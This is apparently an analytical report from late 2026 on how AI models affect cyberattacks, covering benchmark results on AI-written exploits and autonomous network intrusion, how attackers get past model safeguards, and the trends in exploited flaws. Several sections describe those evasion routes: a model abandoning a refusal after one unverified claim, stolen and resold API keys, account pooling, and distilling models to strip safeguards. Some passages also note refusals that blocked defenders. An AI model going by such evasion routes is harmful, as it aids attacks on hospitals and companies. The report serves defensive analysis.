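The earlier of two DeepSeek V4 Pro versions found 69 flaws per run with a false-report rate of 26.3%, while the later one found 50 with a rate of 5.5%. A skilled team could discard the false reports and keep the extra 19 flaws, so it might well prefer the earlier version. Someone who cannot tell good reports from bad ones would be better off with the later version.

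### Four real flaws among 54 alerts

A tool with a low rate of false alarms can still produce mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, the small units that make up its code, and five of them are flawed. A tool that catches 80% of the flaws finds four. If it also flags 5% of the 995 sound functions, it raises about 50 false alarms. Only four of the roughly 54 alerts are then real, and the tool's explanations may all sound equally confident.

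To sort the alerts, the user has to determine whether an outsider could ever reach the suspicious code and whether another part of the program would stop the attack. If an experienced reviewer needs half an hour for each alert, the job takes 27 hours. A beginner might not be able to do it at all. An auditing tool saves an expert a great deal of reading, but checking its alerts still requires expertise that a beginner lacks.

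The proportion of real alerts depends heavily on how much of the code is flawed. If 100 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same tool would produce 80 real alerts and 45 false ones. This probably helps explain why the false-report rates in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment were much lower than in the invented example. Their program had many flaws, and a simple search had already picked out the files most likely to contain them. Each model also reviewed its findings before reporting them. The same models would probably do worse on a web browser whose developers have been removing flaws for 20 years.

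Having the model review its own findings saves labour but also loses real flaws. In the 2026 experiment, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later checks found that 680 of those reports were correct. Many of the 680 duplicated flaws the model had reported elsewhere, so the actual loss was roughly a tenth of the real findings. The models also judged severity poorly, and feedback from the software's maintainers suggested that models usually overstate how serious flaws are.

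Running an exploit is a better check. The group GTG-10007 had its agents test exploits in a lab, which replaced much of the expert's reading with computing time, though somebody still had to build the lab and define success. An attacker can also stop after finding one working flaw, while a defender has to check all 54 alerts.

### Writing exploits for real software

Tests of exploit writing differ in what they give the model. ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used to compare models, gives the model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit, which resembles work on n-days. A harder kind of test gives the model only a piece of ordinary software and a goal, and the model has to find a way in by itself.

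The security company Irregular ran a test of the harder kind with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current software and devices with no planted flaws, though some challenges can be solved with a known flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

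During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One was in a widely used database system, and the model wrote an exploit for it that let it run its own code on the server. It also found and exploited a flaw in a common web browser, but the researchers had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack to one part of the program. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past it.

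These results go well beyond what attackers are publicly known to have done with AI. The exploit_agent system worked from patches for known flaws, and the two-factor bypass was one flaw in one tool. A model that can find new flaws in databases, browsers and phones would help a much more ambitious group. But Irregular saw no successful attack against a target with strong protections throughout.

A separate set of short tasks measured particular skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded 52% of the time at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. This fits GTIG's observation that attackers' agents are fast but noisy. It also suggests that agents won't necessarily become stealthier as they get better at breaking in.

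### Attacks on practice networks

An intruder rarely gets everything they want from a company with a single exploit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to break into one machine after another. In its range The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps.

Short tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, none of which any model could do before April 2025. AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. It estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling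 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well on even the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer estimate their limits precisely.

The ranges lasted only a little longer. This table gives AISI's results for 2026.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
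| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges imitate small networks with no defences, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside. Zero Energy is much more realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that nobody deliberately left a way through it. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

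Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The attacker who broke into 600 FortiGate firewalls early in 2026 could not do this when a tool failed.

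Zero Energy had no security team watching it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to estimate how long a correctly built version would have withstood the attack, but it probably does not explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets is a reason to doubt the first.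 The two findings are compatible because an intruder can look for a mistake in any part of a company network, while a single well-protected product offers fewer chances.

AISI ran these tests with the companies' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. But attackers can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model available for anyone to download since November, matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on three other new ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range.

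In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, attackers could have a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. That date is extrapolated from a short history, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps.

### How much do novices gain?

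Most of these tests don't involve human users, so they can't show how much AI helps a person who knows little about hacking. The best way to find out would be a randomised trial that gave, say, 100 people with no hacking experience an AI model and another 100 only the ordinary internet, then compared how far each group got into a practice network. No such trial seems to have been published.

The nearest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), is small. It followed one computer science student learning to compete in security contests with the help of AI, and surveyed 29 people who had attempted such contests in Austria. The student had about six years of experience running computer systems, so was not a typical beginner. Following one student also can't show how well that student would have done without AI.

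*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the average score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The gain varied a lot between tasks, so these biology results are a poor guide to how much models would help with hacking. The trial is more useful as an example of how to run a similar experiment on hacking.

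The range results are indirect evidence of what a novice could do. If an agent can get through a network alone, a novice who starts it can do so too, with little skill of their own. But the novice would need the model without its safeguards, the right tools connected to it, and a target no harder than the range. The attacker in the OALABS logs seems to have been in roughly that position, with a weaker model. The ranges also don't measure whether a novice could make money from a break-in.

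### How a test differs from an attack

In many tests, the organisers have planted a solution. Even without one, as in Zero Energy, the model has a definite goal and the testers can check whether it has reached it. A criminal's agent may have no way to check whether the files it finds are valuable, or whether a working password belongs to a real account or a trap.

The lack of defenders probably inflates the results more. The ranges that AISI described in July had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have given a real security team 15 hours to notice and shut out the intruder. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which should show much better how agents would do against a well-run company.

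Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. For its estimates of task length, AISI uses simple software around the model and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its range experiments, and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. A determined team could spend more, use better software, combine several models and step in when an agent got stuck. However, AISI's testers already use expert personas. For one test in July, according to OpenAI, they told agents to act as cybersecurity experts and gave them live internet access, so the scores from that test include any effect of the persona.

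Real attackers also don't have to attack the targets that testers choose. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against Zero Energy, but a criminal with an equally capable model could skip a network like that and try thousands of easier ones.

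## What limits these attempts

By December 2026 the best models could find new flaws in databases and get through a realistic practice network on their own, yet most publicly documented attackers were still using stolen passwords and known flaws. One reason is that attackers need time to get new models and learn to use them. The other reasons are AI companies' safeguards, the difficulty of getting good models anonymously, exploits that fail, and victims' defences. Some of these limits weakened a lot during 2026 and others hardly changed.

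### How safeguards work together

Google protects Gemini with classifiers, safeguards built into the model, and account closures. Classifiers are separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can block a request or alert the company. The built-in safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests. Closing an account is slower and often follows a human investigation.

A request to check a router's code looks the same to a model whether it comes from the router's maker or from the hacking group UNC2814. An analyst can identify the hackers if the account connects from a server known to be theirs, but may not look at the account for weeks. Until then, refusals and classifiers have to limit what the hackers get from the model.

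A refusal can also deprive the company of evidence. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, which iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* calls MUDDYCOAST, had relied on public tools before it used Gemini to develop its own malware. If Gemini had refused the group's first question, the group would probably not have pasted in the server address that let Google disrupt its campaign.

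Hackers plan for account closures. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that UNC6201, a Chinese group, had tried to use a public program that opens and cancels premium AI accounts automatically. The developers of the Android malware PROMPTSPY made sure they could replace its Gemini keys without reinstalling it on infected phones. These preparations suggest that closures disrupt hackers' work, but also that a closure may not stop a determined group for long.

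AI companies tightened their safeguards during 2026. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and expanded its probes, detectors that read signals inside the model while it works. In the spring it released Claude Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, and by September it was sending the riskier dual-use work through its verification programme for security professionals.

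None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos. That is consistent with the restrictions on access to it working, although many hackers may have used whatever model was easiest to get. The benefit is also temporary, since November's downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched June's Claude Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. By that measure, holding back a model gives defenders about five months to prepare.

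### Why Google and Talos disagree

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to use it to create capabilities that Google's policies forbid. In August, Cisco Talos reported that safeguards had given little protection, and Gemini was among the tools in its logs.

Part of the difference comes from the samples, because Talos's logs mostly leave out people who gave up after a refusal. Also, Google's analysts tracked UNC795, so they may have examined its requests more closely than a stranger's.

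The type of tool may matter more than the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls* reports that Talos found the same pattern across models and platforms. Talos's logs came from coding agents, which work through a long series of small technical steps, and a step such as reading an error message looks the same in an honest project as in a criminal one.

Google and Talos probably disagree mostly because they counted different things. Google reported that Gemini had declined particular requests, whereas Talos looked at whether people eventually got the help they wanted. Gemini refused some of UNC795's requests but still helped the group with a code auditor, so if Talos had found UNC795's machine, it might well have counted the case as another example of weak protection. Google also closed the group's account, which Talos would not consider when judging the models'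 refusals.

The two findings are compatible because refusals often blocked a request but seldom ended a project. Measuring the full effect of refusals would require following the same users over time and counting how many gave up, took longer or ended up with a worse tool. Neither company has published such a count.

Refusals can be weak when a model has only the user's word to go on. In the Talos study, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the model first described the bulk-mail system owner's work as close to phishing, then reversed that assessment after a single unverified claim. It also produced a justification that the owner had not offered and that the names of the data files contradicted.

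Talos found no sophisticated attempts at evasion in its logs. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary lying was often enough to get past the safeguards, but it doesn't show how well they would withstand a skilled attempt.

In early 2026, safeguards on the large American companies' models could block the most obviously harmful help. Those safeguards are probably somewhat stronger now, but attackers now do less of their work through accounts with these companies, so overall protection may well have fallen.

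### The cost to defenders

Stricter refusals would also stop more defenders. A refusal stopped defenders during Hugging Face's breach in July, and Cisco Talos describes this "safety penalty" as a growing problem for security teams.

The same refusal can harm a defender more than an attacker, who can try another model the same evening. A company responding to a break-in may have only hours, and its contracts may forbid it from sending customers' data to an unapproved model.

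Verified access is meant to give known professionals help that strangers can't get. It works best for people who apply before they need it, and a small hospital may be less likely to do that than a large security company. It could also make some stolen accounts more valuable, because a thief with a verified company's key might get the help reserved for that company. This risk is realistic because suspected ShinyHunters affiliates have already used a victim's key.

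### Stolen keys and resold accounts

In early 2026, most attackers whose choice of model is publicly known depended on commercial AI. The attacker who broke into 600 FortiGate firewalls used at least two commercial services, and Xanthorox's supposedly custom model was commercial AI under another name.

A case from May shows how much an attacker could still do this way. The security company Sophos reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that it found about a dozen agents working inside a customer's network, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant. The agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products, including Sophos's own. They produced nearly 80 modules and saved every result so that the next attempt could improve on it. The attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

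AI companies can cut off attackers who use their models, so attackers have good reason to hide who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a trade in resold access, automated sign-ups that exploit free trials, and software that pools many accounts. It suggested that AI companies look for the network traces of these pooling services.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) lists paid AI services and cloud computing among the things attackers now steal. In March the criminal group TeamPCP tampered with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect to AI models, and used this access to steal cloud keys and other secrets. GTIG warned that the LiteLLM compromise could expose a considerable number of AI keys, but gave no count.

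Criminals steal keys to hide their identity as well as to save money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the practice network Zero Energy cost $168, which is little to a criminal hoping for a $100,000 ransom. Attacking 1,000 such networks at that price would cost $168,000, so free access matters more to someone working on a large scale.

### Models that anyone can download

If an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, no AI company can read the prompts or close the account. This was possible in early 2026, but the published cases from that time mostly involve commercial models. By November, most of the ARTEX copies that investigators examined ran on Chinese models.

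Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees cheap access to AI models as a main cause of the recent attacks. It says attackers combine public frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Of the restraints on attackers, dependence on the large American AI companies has probably weakened the most this year.

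The best downloadable models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the largest need expensive hardware. An attacker can steal computing power from a cloud customer, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing, but the customer may notice the bill. The operator of exploit_agent used both local and commercial models, and may have saved the commercial ones for the hardest work or used the local ones for requests that a commercial model would refuse.

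Hackers could also copy a closed model by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one attempt to do this to Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts. It warned that an adversary could copy a coding model's abilities into a system without safeguards. But the attempts it described came from companies and researchers, so there is little reason to think hackers were getting their models this way.

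### Exploits that don't work

According to Markovic, GTIG complained in November of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". These waste the time of both defenders and the hackers who download them. Checking 300 supposed exploits for one flaw, at 20 minutes each, would take 100 hours.

At the beginning of the year, AI's unreliability strongly limited unskilled attackers. The FortiGate attacker could not work out why an exploit had failed, and in 2025 even GTG-1002's operators had to deal with results that Claude had invented. Unreliability limits attackers less now that agents can run an exploit, read the error and try again. Martin reports that the NCSC lists learning instantly from failure among the advantages that agent frameworks give attackers.

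Agents develop exploits best when the attacker has a safe place to test them. Anyone can install a popular web application on a spare computer and let an agent attack it all night, but few people can get a copy of a power company's control equipment or a records system that one hospital wrote for itself. Without a copy, the agent has to experiment on the victim's system, where each failure may set off an alarm. The poor quality of agents' exploits therefore probably protects unusual systems for longer than popular ones. But owners of unusual systems shouldn't rely on this protection, because those systems are often neglected too, and the FBI found that ARTEX does especially well against old services and supplier portals.

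### Patches, passwords and alarms

Installing a patch protects a system as well as it did in early 2026, but owners have less time to do it.

Greig reports that an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw, without human help, in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public disclosure in February, GTIG saw one group of hackers exploiting the flaw, and within seven days it had seen five more. They stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. Greig gives no evidence that these hackers used AI, but the AI agent's legitimate discovery still led to attacks on owners who had not fixed the flaw in time.

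There will be many more of these races. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. By November the wave seemed to have begun. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says major technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

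Suppose a hospital can test and install 50 updates a month. If the number it receives rises from 40 to 80, it falls another 30 behind every month. Systems like exploit_agent start from patches, so an attacker's agent may be able to use each missed update to find where the hospital is vulnerable.

When an attacker has a valid password, patching doesn't help, but requiring a second proof of identity normally stops an agent as well as it stops a person. CyberInsider also advises organisations to restrict cloud credentials, replace exposed secrets and watch for unusual use of computing power. This was good advice before AI, but people now have less time to correct a mistake. The NCSC warns that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

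Detection also still works, because most agents are noisy. GTIG and the NCSC agree on this, and both expect it to change if attackers begin to care more about stealth. The agents Sophos found in May could be an early sign of that change, since they produced more than 70 techniques for evading security products. It is unclear how many of the techniques worked, but somebody later used the output in a real attack.

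Hiding an intruder's activity on a network is harder to practise than hiding a malicious file. An attacker can buy a copy of a security product and have agents test malware against it hundreds of times in private, but can't rehearse an intrusion in the same way against the victim's own staff and alarms. Software that detects strange behaviour will therefore probably remain useful longer than software that only recognises malicious files.

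### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Software makers also have the complete source code and colleagues who know it well, and they can test without having to avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reports that Google's agent Big Sleep helped find a flaw that hackers were about to use, and that GTIG stopped them before they could.

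The flaws that AI finds tend to be serious. SecurityWeek reports GTIG's finding that they are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on somebody else's machine. This may be partly because researchers direct their agents toward dangerous flaws rather than trivial ones. Fixing such flaws leaves fewer for attackers to find in the long run, but each fix also exposes anyone who is slow to install it to a new n-day.

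David Chismon, another senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This seems right, since a criminal usually loses very little when an agent guesses wrong, but a defensive agent that locks a hospital's doctors out of their records could kill somebody. Defenders therefore have good reasons to keep people in charge, which slows their response.

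### Twenty-two zero-days in August

The number of exploited flaws has risen, as one would expect if the restraints on attackers were weakening overall. GTIG counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Markovic. Yearly totals had been stable, with 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

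Chance alone is a poor explanation for the August figure. If zero-days appeared independently at a rate of eight a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 2,500 years. But zero-days don't appear independently, because one group may use several together and one investigation may uncover many at once. August is also only one month, and people noticed it because the number was high.

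Other totals rose too. The table combines GTIG's counts with figures from Check Point Research. Check Point's earlier numbers are calculated from the percentage increases it published.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits in a month | 8 (2025 average) | 22 (August) |
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August) |
| Exploited flaws | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August) |
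| Publicly reported ransomware victims | about 1,610 (second quarter of 2025) | 2,139 (second quarter) |
| Weekly attacks per organisation | about 2,010 (July 2025) | 2,336 (July) |

The number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 a month in 2026. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig reports that GTIG attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". August's figure of 22 is a little hard to reconcile with that explanation, but GTIG was describing eight months, and one high month is not enough to show a flood.

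These totals cannot isolate the effect of AI on attackers. The number of disclosed flaws also rises when honest researchers use AI to look for them, and a few makers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of this year's disclosures. Disclosures were also growing quickly before agents were common. Annual submissions to the main American database of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to figures that Greig cites from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

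The zero-day count includes only detected exploits, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new. It also can't show who or what wrote the exploits, since a finished exploit may carry no sign of a model. Ransomware totals depend on how many gangs are active and how many victims become public. Check Point Research counted 93 active groups and reports that leaked messages show one of them, The Gentlemen, using AI coding assistants. The messages are good evidence of that group's AI use, but they provide very little evidence about whether the other 92 groups use AI.

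AI could also help attackers without changing the number of victims. A gang that finishes its work in half the time might steal more from each victim or work fewer hours.

Comparing different kinds of software would be more informative. Agents can easily read the patches for open-source web applications, but they have much more trouble with equipment whose code nobody outside the manufacturer has seen. If attackers' use of AI explains the rise, the time between a patch and the first attack should have fallen most for the open-source applications. If it fell equally for both, something else is probably responsible.

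### "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster"

The NCSC bases its judgement on incidents rather than on counts of flaws. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In its view, agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, keep trying and cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

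The NCSC also wrote that the tools the agents use give attackers no new capability, but it described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". The statements are compatible because any hacker could already run one of these tools against one company, but few had the resources to run all of them against hundreds of companies around the clock and read every result.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had warned of a surge in newly discovered flaws but said experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, Martin reports. This seems to contradict both GTIG's totals and the NCSC's later post. The word "corresponding" may explain the first conflict, since disclosures more than doubled while exploitation rose by less. The second may arise because many agent attacks use weak passwords and forgotten keys, which aren't included in a count of exploited software flaws.

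No published figure supports the "marked rise". Investigators also learnt to recognise ARTEX during the autumn, so they may now recognise AI assistance in attacks where they would have missed it in August. Better recognition probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because requests for Wiz's investigators tripled over much the same period, and victims need help whether or not anyone recognises the framework.

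According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. But organisations that already follow good practice have fewer break-ins to report, so the agency's cases come disproportionately from those that don't. Good practice is also difficult to follow everywhere. Martin writes that attackers reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October, and the Commission presumably has more security staff than most of the organisations the advice is for.

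The NCSC earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest updates. That forecast has held up well. In its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

The NCSC's tone became more urgent in early December. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. This warning is about what the newest models can do, so it is consistent with the agency's November post, which described attacks that had already happened, many of them with cheap models.
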